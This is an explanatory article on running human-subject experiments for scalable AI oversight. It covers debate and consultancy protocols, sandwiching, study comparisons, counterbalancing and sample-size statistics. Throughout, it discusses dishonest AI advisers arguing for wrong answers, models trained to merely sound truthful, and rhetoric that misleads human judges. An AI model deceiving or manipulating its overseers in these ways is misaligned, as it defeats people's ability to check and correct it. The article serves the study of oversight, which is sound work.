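# Running human-subject studies for AI oversight research

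## What a human-subject study of oversight is

A human-subject study of AI oversight is an experiment in which people judge the work of an AI system and researchers check their verdicts against answers they already know. Some people work alone, while others get help, often from AI. If the people with help are right more often, the help has made human supervision more reliable, at least on that task. Most of these experiments belong to a field called scalable oversight, which studies how to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors.

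The need comes from how developers train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score or compare a model's outputs, and training then pushes the model towards outputs like those that scored well. This works as long as people can tell a good answer from a bad one. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) warn in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that once people can't, training will produce models that merely sound truthful.

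Researchers have proposed a number of oversight protocols, which are fixed procedures for helping a person evaluate an AI's answer. The best known is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person decides between them. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018. They reasoned that if lying is harder than refuting a lie, a debater's best strategy is to tell the truth. This holds only if an ordinary person who reads both sides tends to notice which one is lying. Theory alone can't settle whether people do, so researchers need to test this by having people judge debates and measuring how often they identify the liar.

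Researchers who want to know how well people judge have to study people, because language models used as judges are an uncertain guide, though they are much cheaper and researchers run them by the thousand. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reported 88% accuracy for human judges of debates and 76% for model judges. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) found the reverse, with 78.5% for model judges given human-like personas and 70.1% for people. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) found that people improved after reading a debate, while only one of five commercial models, when left with their own beliefs, improved by a statistically significant margin. Those models were already right at least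 84% of the time before the debate, so they had less room to improve.

### The parts of a study

The judge is the person who decides whether an answer is correct. The question is usually multiple choice, often with two options. Researchers need to be able to trust its official answer, because that answer is their only measure of the judge's accuracy, and an error in it would mark a good judge wrong, whatever help the judge had. Michael and colleagues took their questions from QuALITY, a public set of reading-comprehension questions about short stories, and kept only those that every earlier reader with unlimited time had answered correctly. Even so, people who knew the stories later rated about a tenth of the official answers as arguable and a few as wrong, and the researchers concluded that even an ideal judge might score only about 92.5%. Carro and colleagues wrote their own pairs of true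 and false statements from published sources, and no domain expert (a person with professional knowledge of the subject) checked them.

A condition is the kind of help a judge gets. The simplest is the unassisted baseline, in which judges see comparable questions without AI help. Khan and colleagues call these judges "naive", and theirs scored 60% on two-option questions, where guessing would score 50%. Some researchers instead record each judge's verdict before and after the AI's help. Michael and colleagues did a version of this, asking judges for a probability before they read any argument. In 91% of debates it was between 45% and 55%, so the judges started with almost no idea which answer was right.

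Debate studies need a baseline besides the unaided judge, and the usual one is consultancy. The judge talks to one consultant, who argues for one of the two answers and is right half the time. The judge doesn't know when the consultant is right, and a judge who always believes the consultant will score 50%. Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst-case version of RLHF, in which one persuasive and possibly dishonest expert faces a person who can't check the facts. Debate differs from it only by adding an opponent.

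A judgement is one judge's verdict on one question under one condition. It is the unit that researchers count and pay for, and it usually comes with a stated confidence. An overseer could act on the confident verdicts and send the doubtful ones elsewhere. When Khan and colleagues discarded every debate judgement below 75% confidence, they kept 65% of the questions, and accuracy on those rose to 94%. This only works if judges are well calibrated, meaning that answers they give at 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time.

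### Sandwiching

The AI in such an experiment has to know more than the judges, so that there is something to oversee, and someone else has to know more than the AI, so that the judges' verdicts can be marked. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed a design that meets both requirements, called sandwiching because the AI's ability sits between that of ordinary people and that of experts. Her example was medical advice. A language model has taken in more medical research than any one doctor, along with a lot of rubbish. The experiment tests whether a group of people with no medical training can get reliably sound advice from it without asking a doctor or opening a textbook. Doctors are involved only at the end, when they assess how the group did.

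Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran a simplified version of the proposal as an experiment in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. They replaced the live experts with an answer key, as most later researchers have done, and let people question the model without retraining it. For each task, they also left out the results of one worker who had outscored the model without help, since the bottom layer is meant for people who do worse than the model. They admit that dropping the best workers makes it harder to notice cases where AI help does nothing.

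There are several ways to create the gap in knowledge. Bowman and colleagues used exam questions from specialist subjects. Michael and colleagues, and later Khan and colleagues, let the debaters read a story but showed the judge only the snippets that the debaters chose to quote. Carro and colleagues used obscure scientific topics, such as the synthesis of mirror-image molecules, and a debater that knows more than most people about most subjects. Hiding the text creates the cleanest gap because the judge can't have learned the answer elsewhere, but it gives the debaters an advantage only in information. Khan and colleagues concede that future models may instead be ahead in reasoning or some other skill, and better reasoning may be much harder to check than a quotation.

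### One question, from screen to score

Michael and colleagues published full transcripts, so a reader can follow a single question from start to finish. In one example, the judge must decide why Pashkov, a Russian spy in the science fiction story *The Cool War*, sold small arms to some Cubans. Answer A, which is correct, is that he wanted to use them as a scapegoat for his own plans. Answer B is that he wanted them to cause trouble for the Americans. The judge has never read the story and can't open it.

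The judge's screen shows the question, the two answers, the debate so far and the passages the debaters have quoted. Before the debate starts, the judge enters a probability of 50% for each answer. Two human debaters, standing in for capable future AI systems, then write their opening arguments without seeing each other's.

Debater A argues that Pashkov used the Cubans as cover, and quotes them complaining, while under arrest, that a Russian framed them. Debater B quotes Pashkov telling the Cubans at the arms sale that his side favours any disturbance close to the United States. The judge misses A's mention of the arms, lowers their confidence in A to 30%, and asks both sides for more. A points out the mistake in the second round. The judge admits it, raises their confidence in A to 60%, and asks how buying arms led to an arrest. A's third speech has the decisive quotation, in which Pashkov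 takes an invoice from the Cubans and leaves it in a stolen car. B is still quoting the sale, which comes earlier in the story. The judge goes to 99% on A and ends the debate.

The score for a judgement in this study is

S = log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the probability that the judge finally gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to go on for another round. Here log₂(0.99) is about −0.01 and the two extra rounds cost 0.10, for a total of about −0.11. Zero is the ceiling. A judge who shrugs and stops at once on 50% gets −1.

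The logarithm makes this a proper scoring rule, meaning that judges maximize their expected score by reporting what they believe. Suppose a judge is 70% sure of A. Reporting 70% gives an expected score, before the deduction for rounds, of 0.7 × log₂(0.7) + 0.3 × log₂(0.3), or about −0.88. Reporting 99% to look decisive gives about −2.0, because the 30% chance of being wrong carries a much larger penalty. The deduction for each round discourages judges from prolonging the debate until they have seen most of the story.

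A different judge got the same question under consultancy, with a consultant arguing for B. At one point the judge asked outright what evidence a person defending A would use. The consultant mentioned the Cubans' arrest and called A a tough sell, but never brought up the invoice in the stolen car. The judge stayed mostly around 50% through eleven speeches and finished with 40% on A, the correct answer. By the formula, that scores about −1.8, well below the score for answering 50% at the start.

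Michael and colleagues picked these transcripts as illustrations, so they don't show how often debate helps. Overall, judges were right in 84% of 154 human debates and 74% of 96 human consultancies. As in this consultancy, the judge failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant in 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict.

### Eight studies and their headline results

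The oldest question in these studies is whether people working with an AI can do better than either the people or the AI alone. Bowman and colleagues hired workers to chat with a language model about exam questions. The workers scored 75% with the model and 57% without it, while the model alone scored no more than 66% with any prompt the researchers tried. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed those data in *Confirmation bias* and found that, on the exam questions, workers who went beyond a single exchange with the model were less likely to answer correctly. This suggested that much of the gain came from workers relying on their own answer when they knew it and otherwise trusting the model. That strategy helps less and less as models come to know everything the person knows.

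In their first study, Recchia and colleagues recruited 192 crowdworkers (people who take short paid tasks through an online platform) and told them that the AI was usually but not always right. Half of them read the AI's arguments for both possible answers before talking to it. Reading these arguments helped when the AI was wrong but made no difference overall. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), the version published in conference proceedings, limits these null results to the simple protocols tested.

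*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports a more hopeful result from fact-checking. Crowdworkers checked sentences written by Google's Gemini models and were right 75.1% of the time, while an AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time. When people judged only the sentences on which the AI was unsure and the AI judged the rest, their combined accuracy was 89.3%. Showing those people the AI's search results and evidence raised it to 91.3%. Showing them the AI's verdict and confidence caused over-reliance, which means accepting an AI's answer when it is wrong.

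The remaining recent studies deal with the beliefs judges bring to a debate. Rahman and colleagues recruited people for their views on COVID-19, half mainstream and half sceptical, and had them judge factual claims about the disease. Final accuracy was 70.1% after debate and 60.0% after consultancy, though among the sceptics alone the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Carro and colleagues also balanced people with true and false starting beliefs. They used 507 judges across five experiments, but the headline rise in accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% comes from one experiment with 92 judges. Accuracy started low because the researchers deliberately included people with false beliefs. The final figure is an improvement, but at about eight points above chance it is still too low for dependable supervision.

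In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) looked for ways to make debate fail. They rewrote one side's speeches in debates about detective stories, adding jargon, padding, fallacies or an early anchor. Verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side, whether or not that side was the truthful one. The researchers kept only rewrites that had already swayed at least one model judge, so the figure doesn't estimate how far ordinary debates mislead people.

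| Study | Date | Judges | Task | Headline result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowman and colleagues | 2022 | 10 hired workers, 8 in the analysis | Exam questions; reading against the clock | Exam questions: 75% with AI chat, 57% alone |
| Michael and colleagues | 2023 | 19 people, who also served as debaters | Questions about a hidden story | Debate 84%, consultancy 74% |
| Khan and colleagues | 2024 | 21 trained judges, 953 test judgements | Questions about a hidden story, AI debaters | Debate 88%, consultancy 78%, no help 60% |
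| Rahman and colleagues | 2025 | 68 crowdworkers, half mainstream and half sceptical on COVID-19 | COVID-19 claims | Debate 70.1%, consultancy 60.0% |
| Recchia and colleagues | 2025 preprint, 2026 in print | 192 crowdworkers in Study 1 | Specialist questions, with an AI right 75% of the time | No overall gain from reading arguments for both answers |
| Jain and colleagues | 2025 | Crowdworkers, 475 in the first round | Fact-checking AI-written sentences | AI alone 87.7%, AI plus people with evidence 91.3% |
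| Liu and colleagues | October 2026 | 369 crowdworkers | Detective stories | Manipulative rhetoric moved verdicts 8.6 points |
| Carro and colleagues | October 2026 | 507 crowdworkers over five experiments | Science and technology claims | 41.3% before debate, 57.6% after; no gain from consultancy |

The percentages in the column are hard to compare because random guessing would be right 25% of the time in Bowman and colleagues' study, which offered four answers to each question, and 50% of the time in the debate studies.

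The models in the older studies are also long out of date. Bowman and colleagues used an early Anthropic chat model, Michael and colleagues used GPT-4 for their AI debaters, and Khan and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo. Recchia and colleagues published more recently, but they used a 2023 version of GPT-4. These studies are still worth reading for their methods, but their accuracy figures are out of date too.

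A study's result can depend on the age of the model it uses. Michael and colleagues ran debates with GPT-4 as well as with humans, and debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared with GPT-4. Judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with consultancy. The reason seems to be that GPT-4 was bad at deception. Judges were right 87% of the time when the GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer, but only 74% when it argued for the right one. Skilled human consultants arguing for the wrong answer fooled their judges 40% of the time. If the consultant is bad at deception, a study will find that debate adds little, but that finding may not hold for a better deceiver.

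## Choosing what to compare and who sees which question

Suppose judges using an oversight protocol are right 73% of the time. To interpret that number, readers need to know how often the same people are right alone, how often the AI is right alone, and how often people are right when they have the AI but no protocol. Without these comparisons, readers can't tell whether the judges already knew the answers, copied the AI, or would have done just as well with the AI and no protocol.

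In the first study by Recchia and colleagues, judges who read the AI's arguments for both answers and then chatted with it were right 73% of the time. Before any help, judges were right 55% of the time, so someone reporting only these two numbers could claim a gain of 18 points. But judges who chatted with the AI without reading the arguments scored 69%, and the four-point difference was small enough to be due to chance. The AI alone was right on 75% of the questions, so the judges would have done slightly better by copying its answers.

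*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) calls the unassisted baseline "direct question-answering". Its judges were weaker language models standing in for people, but the comparison works the same way with humans.

The model's score without human help depends on how hard the researchers try to get good answers from it. Bowman and colleagues got 57.2% on exam questions with a bare prompt and 61.9% when they added five solved examples. They got 65.6% by also having the model reason step by step twenty times and keeping the reasoning that a scoring model rated highest. Workers using the model scored 75.4%, which is about 18 points above the bare prompt but only about 10 above the best of the three methods.

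Researchers who combine several judges' verdicts need a baseline that combines verdicts in the same way. When Bowman and colleagues had four unassisted workers vote, with more weight for confident answers, the group scored 66.0% on the exam questions, as good as the model's best result. The same kind of vote among assisted workers scored 78.0%. Comparing 78.0% with the 57.2% that individual unassisted workers scored would attribute to the AI a gain that came partly from voting.

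### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

Bowman and colleagues measured the judge alone and the AI alone, but they did not compare against a judge who answers the questions they know and otherwise takes the AI's answer. Such a judge can beat both the unassisted judge and the AI without ever noticing a mistake by the AI.

Recchia and colleagues looked for signs of this rule in the transcripts, which Bowman and colleagues shared with them. On exam questions, workers sent an average of 4.5 messages when they were right and 5.6 when they were wrong. Each extra message was associated with about 7% lower odds of a correct answer. Accuracy was highest when workers didn't message the model at all, as expected if they skipped the chat on questions they already knew. The pattern was stronger in Bowman and colleagues' replication with a better model, where workers averaged 3.6 messages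 when they were right and 5.8 when they were wrong.

Some rough arithmetic shows how far the rule could go. Exam questions had four options, so a worker who knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest will score k + 0.25(1 − k). Unassisted workers scored 57.2%, which makes k about 0.43. If they take the model's answer on the other 57% of questions, and the model is right on 57.2% of those, their score is

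0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572 ≈ 0.756

The assisted workers scored 75.4%, which doesn't require any skill at judging the AI. The score doesn't prove that they followed the rule, though, because real people partly know some answers, and the model probably does worse on the questions that people can't answer.

The transcripts can't show whether cross-examining the model helped either, because people talk longer about hard questions, so long conversations would go with wrong answers even if it did. Recchia and colleagues say only that the rule may explain some of the gain. They found no link between the number of messages and accuracy on the other task, which gave workers five minutes to answer a question about a long story. They think the rule was no use there because nobody had time to read the story. The same arithmetic predicts about 72% accuracy on that task. Workers scored 76.8%, but with 100 questions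 the difference could be noise.

A researcher can make the rule useless by choosing questions that judges know almost nothing about. Recchia and colleagues did this in their own experiments, which used questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, and their judges scored lower than the AI.

### An adviser who is usually right

Michael and colleagues had the adviser in consultancy argue for the right answer half the time so that judges would start from even odds, as they do in a debate. With this split, researchers also get as many judgements with a lying adviser as with an honest one, so they can measure both cases equally well.

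AI systems are usually right, and people know it. In open consultancy, the AI picks the answer it thinks is correct and argues for it. A judge who always believes the AI therefore scores as well as the AI does, which was 75% in the studies by Recchia and colleagues, rather than 50%. An oversight protocol has to do better than this strategy, which takes the judge no effort. Recchia and colleagues wrote that they knew of no published test in which a protocol had done so with human judges and a frontier model as the adviser. Roger, who introduced the term "open consultancy" in 2024, had an even harder comparison in mind, with an AI trained to make its chosen answer as convincing as possible.

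What researchers tell judges also matters. Recchia and colleagues didn't give theirs the 75% figure, but judges who know only that the AI is usually right still have a good reason to defer to it when in doubt. In their second study, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they saw the AI's answer and then researched online for about 20 minutes. Afterwards they were more confident in the AI's answer, even when it was wrong. One participant, unable to settle a legal question, leaned towards the AI because "more often than not, AI is correct".

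An adviser who is right half the time lets researchers test whether judges can resist a persuasive liar, while one who is usually right lets them test whether judges notice the occasional mistake of a system they trust. Recchia and colleagues argue that real overseers will often be in the second position, because they will know or guess what the AI has claimed before they start checking. Recchia and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers consider open consultancy as a baseline. Its drawback is that few judgements involve an error. Only 12 of the 48 questions in the second study had a wrong AI answer, so overall accuracy mostly reflected the cases where deferring to the AI gave the right answer. A researcher using this design should report accuracy separately for right and wrong advice.

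It's also best to choose the AI's output in advance. In their first study, Recchia and colleagues asked the model each question beforehand to find out which ones it got wrong, then let judges chat with it live. Judges reached the right answer in 72 conversations about the questions it had missed, but in 20 of those the model had given the right answer this time, so the judge hadn't caught an error. In the second study, the researchers showed everyone the same prewritten answer.

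### One condition per judge, or all of them

In a between-judge design, each judge sees one condition. In a within-judge design, each judge sees every condition, and the researchers compare each judge's results across conditions.

Comparing people with themselves helps because judges differ a great deal. In the second study by Recchia and colleagues, a separate group of ten people researched the same 48 questions without AI help, and their accuracy ranged from 50% to 90%. In a small study that gives each group a different condition, two or three strong judges in the same group could create a gap between conditions on their own. Bowman and colleagues had five people per task, so they had little choice but to give everyone both conditions.

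The argument against showing each judge more than one condition is that the first can affect how they judge the next. Someone who has just watched two AIs argue fluently for opposite answers may be more suspicious of a single adviser. For this reason, Carro and colleagues gave each person only one debate or consultancy, whereas Rahman and colleagues' judges saw several debates.

The weakness of between-judge designs is that the groups may not start out equal, as happened in Carro and colleagues' study. Their debate group rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, while their consultancy group fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. Debate comes out 8.9 points ahead on final scores and 18.8 points ahead on change from the starting score, but about ten of those 18.8 points come from the debate group's lower start. With 92 and 80 judges, the standard error on the 8.9-point gap is between seven and eight points, so the final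 scores alone don't establish that debate beat consultancy.

Average pay also differed between the conditions, at £16.93 an hour for debate and £11.48 for consultancy. Randomly assigning participants within a single study and paying everyone the same would remove that difference.

As a rule of thumb, a study with hundreds of crowdworkers can assign each person to one condition, but a study with a dozen trained judges usually has to assign each judge to more than one. Researchers can also mix the designs. In their first study, Recchia and colleagues randomly assigned each person to one protocol but gave everybody one question from each of the four subjects, so an unusually easy subject couldn't favour either protocol.

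### The order of conditions

If each judge sees several conditions, their order can affect the results. Bowman and colleagues had every worker answer 100 questions with the model and then 100 different questions without it. They point out that if workers improved with practice, this would raise the unassisted score and shrink the gap they hoped to find. That is true of learning, but workers can also get tired or bored, which would lower the unassisted score and widen the gap. Within the assisted questions, workers' accuracy rose by only 0.7% on average from the first half to the second, although they saw the correct answer after every question. So learning was probably small, but that doesn't rule out fatigue later on.

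The simplest remedy is to have half the judges start with each condition. The researchers can then check whether the order made a difference.

Questions need to be counterbalanced across conditions. Bowman and colleagues drew a separate random sample for each condition, so nobody saw a question twice, but one sample could have been easier than the other. If half the judges get sample X with help and sample Y without, and the other half get the reverse, any difference in difficulty cancels out.

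The order in which conditions are introduced can also distort comparisons in a study that runs for months. Michael and colleagues collected data from February to August 2023, but they developed consultancy only in June and added AI debaters in July. The participants also changed over the spring and summer as the researchers hired different people. When the team began regular feedback sessions, the judges were already experienced with human debates but were still learning how to question a consultant. Their general experience would have helped them in consultancy, but their unfamiliarity with the format would have hurt them.

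The researchers tried to correct for the change in judges with a statistical model:

P(correct) = σ(β₀ + βₛ + uⱼ + uₛⱼ)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. β₀ is performance in human debate, βₛ is the effect of switching to condition s, uⱼ is judge j's general skill, and uₛⱼ is that judge's particular skill in condition s. Their estimates were 1.8 for β₀ and −0.7 for the effect of switching to human consultancy, which give a typical judge about 86% accuracy in debate and 75% in consultancy. The difference had a p-value of 0.0487, just under the usual cutoff of 0.05. They also found no clear sign that a few stories or questions had decided the results.

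These checks account for who judged what but not when, because the model has no term for the date or for a judge's experience so far. The finding may well be right, but the evidence would be stronger if both conditions had run from the start.

Recchia and colleagues changed their second study partway through as well, with much less damage. After 67 people had finished, the researchers rewrote the instructions and added a bonus for correct answers, and 39 more people took part under the new rules. In both waves, half the people got only the AI's answer and half also got a list of AI-written research questions, so the change affected both groups alike and they could still be compared within each wave. People with the list were slightly less accurate in the first wave (72% against 74%), and the list made no detectable difference in the second.

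### Stories, answer positions and debating order

Michael and colleagues let each person judge only one question per story, because a judge who has read a debate about a story already knows something about it. Different people could judge the same question. The same caution applies to any questions that share background facts, such as several questions about one patient or one piece of software.

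It isn't clear how much answering one question helps a judge answer a related one. Carro and colleagues tested something close to this by showing judges a debate on one claim and then asking about another claim on the same topic. Accuracy was 50.6% before the debate and 58.4% after, which is too close to chance to show that the debate helped with the other claim. A researcher who gives the same judge related questions is assuming that this effect is small, and can avoid the assumption by writing more questions.

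People and models may also favour the option on the left. In the second study by Recchia and colleagues, the correct answer was A on exactly half of the questions the AI got right and exactly half of those it got wrong. If only the overall split had been balanced, a judge with a habit of picking A might have looked unusually good at spotting the AI's errors. Shuffling the positions at random for each judge achieves much the same balance on average.

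Speaking order can also influence the judges of a debate. Carro and colleagues had both debaters write each round at the same time, because earlier work had found that judges could favour whoever spoke second. They ran each pair of claims in both orders, so 100 pairs produced 200 debates. Michael and colleagues randomly assigned which debater defended which answer. They held back each speech until both debaters had finished, because the dishonest debater often took longer to write and judges might have noticed.

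### Asking for a belief first

Carro and colleagues asked each person for their beliefs before the debate instead of recruiting a separate group to answer without help. Judges first chose between two general statements, such as whether or not humans have built reliable supersonic aircraft. They then chose between two specific claims on the same topic, such as two accounts of American policy on supersonic flight in the 1970s, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. After reading the debate, they answered the specific question again. Rahman and colleagues had taken a similar approach.

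Recording judges' answers before and after the debate or consultancy lets researchers count changes of mind in both directions. In the debate group, 21% of judges went from wrong to right and 4% from right to wrong, compared with 20% and 22.5% in the consultancy group. More than two in five consultancy judges switched sides, but overall accuracy barely changed, so accuracy alone might suggest that the adviser had no effect. The consultancy group's average confidence also rose from 57 to 73.

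Carro and colleagues tried to balance true and false starting beliefs by randomly dropping responses from the larger side, but the final consultancy group still had 48 people with true beliefs and 32 with false ones, while the debate group had 47 and 45. It's cheaper and tidier to ask for the general belief first and then randomly assign people to conditions within each belief group, because no responses have to be discarded.

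A judge's first estimate is a poor substitute for a judge-alone group if judges later get more time or better tools. In the second study by Recchia and colleagues, judges' first estimates were barely better than even odds. After seeing the AI's answer and doing their research, the judges who got no extra list were right 74% of the time. Ten people who did the research without any AI scored 73%. That group is small, but its score suggests that most of the gain could have come from 20 minutes with a search engine.

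Asking participants what they believe before they get help may also change how they use that help. Bowman and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues, which found that people and AI worked together less well when the AI answered before the person had tried the problem. Researchers who ask for an initial belief should therefore ask in every condition and expect their results to apply best to overseers who also commit to a view before seeing the AI's.

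### A worked assignment

A study could compare open consultancy with debate using 40 judges and 16 questions, each from a different story. The researchers run the AI on all the questions beforehand and sort them into two sets of eight, X and Y. In each set, the AI's own answer is right on six questions and wrong on two. The correct answer is in position A for three of the six questions the AI gets right and one of the two it gets wrong. The researchers randomly assign the judges to four groups.

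| Group | First eight questions | Last eight questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (10 judges) | Set X, open consultancy | Set Y, debate |
| 2 (10 judges) | Set Y, open consultancy | Set X, debate |
| 3 (10 judges) | Set X, debate | Set Y, open consultancy |
| 4 (10 judges) | Set Y, debate | Set X, open consultancy |

Every question gets 20 judgements under each condition, and each condition comes first for half the judges. The software shuffles the questions within each block and asks judges for a probability before showing them any help. A fifth group of ten judges answers both sets without AI, under the same time limit, to measure how well judges do alone. The AI alone scores 75% by construction, which is the score debate has to beat.

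If the order matters, for instance because judges become warier of the single adviser after seeing debates, the researchers can analyze only the first eight questions. This leaves a between-judge study without order effects, with 20 people in each condition but half the data. A real study would need many more than 16 questions, but it could use the same four rows.

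## How many judgements are needed

Forty judges who each answer eight questions with debate and eight with consultancy produce 320 judgements per condition. Whether that is enough depends on how large a gap the researchers want to detect and on how correlated the judgements are.

Researchers usually aim for 80% statistical power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a given size if it exists. They count an effect as detected when the p-value is below 0.05. The p-value is the chance of seeing a gap at least as large as the observed one if the two conditions were equally good.

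### The calculation for two conditions

Suppose judges are right 84% of the time with debate and 74% with consultancy, as in the human debates run by Michael and colleagues. If every judgement is independent of the others, each condition needs roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies. The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power (its likeness to 84% accuracy is a coincidence). The terms in square brackets measure how much right-or-wrong answers vary by luck. Putting in the numbers gives

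n = 7.84 × (0.134 + 0.192) ÷ 0.01 ≈ 256

A slightly more exact formula gives 259, so the study needs about 260 judgements per condition, or 520 in all. The formula divides by the square of the gap, so small gaps take many more judgements to detect.

| Accuracy in one condition | Accuracy in the other | Judgements per condition |
|---|---|---|
| 84% | 64% | 75 |
| 84% | 69% | 125 |
| 84% | 74% | 260 |
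| 84% | 79% | 950 |
| 60% | 50% | 390 |

The last row shows that a ten-point gap takes more judgements when accuracy is close to 50%, where luck has the most influence.

Michael and colleagues had 154 debates and 96 consultancies, which gives a study slightly less than a 50% chance of detecting a true ten-point gap. They did detect one, but a study this small tends to overestimate any gap it detects, because only an observed gap of about ten points or more reaches significance. If debate's true advantage were five points, every significant result in its favour would show a gap at least twice that size. Anyone planning a replication should therefore assume a smaller gap than the published one. Detecting a seven-point gap, for example, takes about 500 judgements per condition.

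It's also safer to decide the smallest worthwhile improvement in percentage points, and calculate the sample size from that, than to rely on a standard effect size. Carro and colleagues calculated in advance that they needed 200 people across ten groups, assuming a "medium" effect, a conventional setting in statistics software. Their calculation was for testing whether the protocol's effect depended on people's starting beliefs. In a simple comparison of two conditions with accuracy near 50%, the same setting would mean a gap of 25 percentage points, much larger than most oversight protocols have produced.

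All these figures count usable judgements, meaning those left after a study's exclusions. Liu and colleagues collected 400 and kept 369, while Carro and colleagues recruited about 690 people and kept 507. A researcher who needs 260 usable judgements per condition would have to collect about 280 at Liu's exclusion rate, or about 355 at Carro's.

### Judges who answer many questions

The formula assumes independent judgements, but two judgements by the same person have something in common. A careful judge tends to be right on both and a careless one wrong on both. This is clustering, and it means that the twentieth judgement from one person adds less information than a first judgement from somebody new. Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect:

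design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

The design effect is 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of judgements per judge and ρ is the correlation between two judgements by the same judge. Dividing the total number of judgements by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent judgements. If ρ is 0.03 and each judge gives 19 judgements, the design effect is 1 + 18 × 0.03 = 1.54, so 400 judgements are equivalent to about 260 independent ones.

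A panel of 21 judges, the size Khan and colleagues used, would therefore need about 400 judgements per condition to match 260 independent ones. If ρ is 0.05, it would need about 650. Hiring more judges is much more efficient than asking the same judges for more judgements.

| Judges per condition | ρ = 0.03 | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 400 | 650 | No number is enough |
| 40 | 315 | 365 | 670 |
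| 100 | 275 | 285 | 315 |

However many questions they answer, k judges are never worth more than k/ρ independent judgements, where ρ is the correlation between judgements by the same judge. For 21 judges and a ρ of 0.10, the limit is 210. If a study needs more than that, no number of questions per judge is enough. This problem disappears if each crowdworker judges a single question, which is a strong argument for large crowds where the task allows it.

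Few studies report ρ, but readers can sometimes work it out. Michael and colleagues fitted a statistical model that estimates how much judges' skill varied, as a variance σ² on the log-odds scale. Multiplying σ² by p(1 − p) gives approximately ρ. The variance was 0.2 in human debate, which gives a ρ of about 0.03, and 0.5 in human consultancy, which gives about 0.10. Judges apparently differed more in how well they could question a single adviser than in how well they could follow a debate. Both estimates are rough because the study had only 19 participants.

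Recchia and colleagues had ten people research 48 questions without AI, and their scores had a standard deviation of 12 points. Luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about six points among equally skilled people, and the excess gives another estimate of ρ, about 0.05. Among people who saw the AI's answers, the standard deviation was only four to six points, no more than luck would produce. This makes sense if most of them were following the same AI.

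Giving every judge both conditions recovers part of what clustering costs. The sample sizes in the table assume that different people judge each condition. When the same people judge both, the design effect for the comparison becomes

1 + (m − 1)ρ − mρ₂

where m now counts judgements per judge in each condition and ρ₂ is the correlation between two judgements by the same judge in different conditions. If ρ₂ is half of ρ, the 400 judgements per condition fall to about 310, and the 650 to about 360. If the two correlations are equal, clustering by judge costs nothing. That is unlikely, because some people are better at one protocol than another. In the model by Michael and colleagues, 0.3 of the 0.5 variance in consultancy was skill specific to consultancy, which the pairing would not cancel.

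### Questions that many judges answer

Judgements can be grouped by question as well as by judge. In their second study, Recchia and colleagues collected 5,088 judgements on only 48 questions. The standard deviation on the log-odds scale was 0.85 between questions and only 0.29 between people. With another hundred people, the researchers would have learned more about those 48 questions but very little about how the method works on others.

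As with judges, using the same questions in both conditions cancels differences in difficulty, but not differences in how much the help improves judgements from one question to the next. This matters for the rhetoric experiment by Liu and colleagues, in which 369 people gave one judgement each. No two judgements shared a judge, but all of the debates came from four detective stories. The researchers rewrote the true and the false side of each story equally often, so an easy story couldn't create the effect. But rhetoric that works in these four stories might have less effect in others, and the main analysis has no term for the story.

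Even a small correlation between judgements on the same topic can matter when each topic has many judgements. Carro and colleagues ran standard tests on their model judges because correctness within a topic was nearly uncorrelated, with ρ at or below 0.04. But with as many as 400 judgements on ten topics, or 40 per topic, a ρ of 0.04 would give a design effect of 1 + 39 × 0.04 = 2.56. The true design effect is probably smaller, because their tests looked at changes from before to after the debate, which removes some of the shared difficulty. Researchers should multiply ρ by the cluster size before deciding to ignore it.

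### Mixed-effects models

The design effect is mainly useful for planning. To analyse the data, most researchers use a mixed-effects model, which estimates the effect of the protocol while allowing for differences between judges and between questions. A simple version for comparing debate with consultancy is

logit P(correct) = β₀ + β₁D + uⱼ + w_q

The logit function turns a probability into log-odds, and D is 1 for debate and 0 for consultancy. β₁ is the effect the researchers want to estimate, uⱼ is judge j's skill, and w_q is how easy question q is. The model treats judges and questions as random draws from larger populations and estimates how much each population varies. That variation widens the uncertainty around β₁.

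This version assumes that debate helps every judge equally. If each judge sees both conditions, the model should usually include a random slope, which lets the benefit differ from judge to judge. Leaving it out can make a result look more certain than it is. In their second study, Recchia and colleagues analysed the change in people's log-odds in two ways. In a t-test on one average per person, the group with the list of research questions improved less (p = 0.09). A mixed model of the individual answers gave nearly the same gap, with p = 0.010. The mixed model let people start at different levels but assumed that everyone in a group improved by the same amount. This probably explains why its standard error was 0.06, while the published standard deviations imply about 0.09 for the t-test. The t-test was the planned main analysis and is the safer of the two here.

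Mixed models can also fail. Sometimes the software can't find a best set of estimates, which statisticians call a failure to converge. Sometimes it reports a singular fit, usually because it has estimated the variation of some term as zero. In both cases, the model is often too complex for the data.

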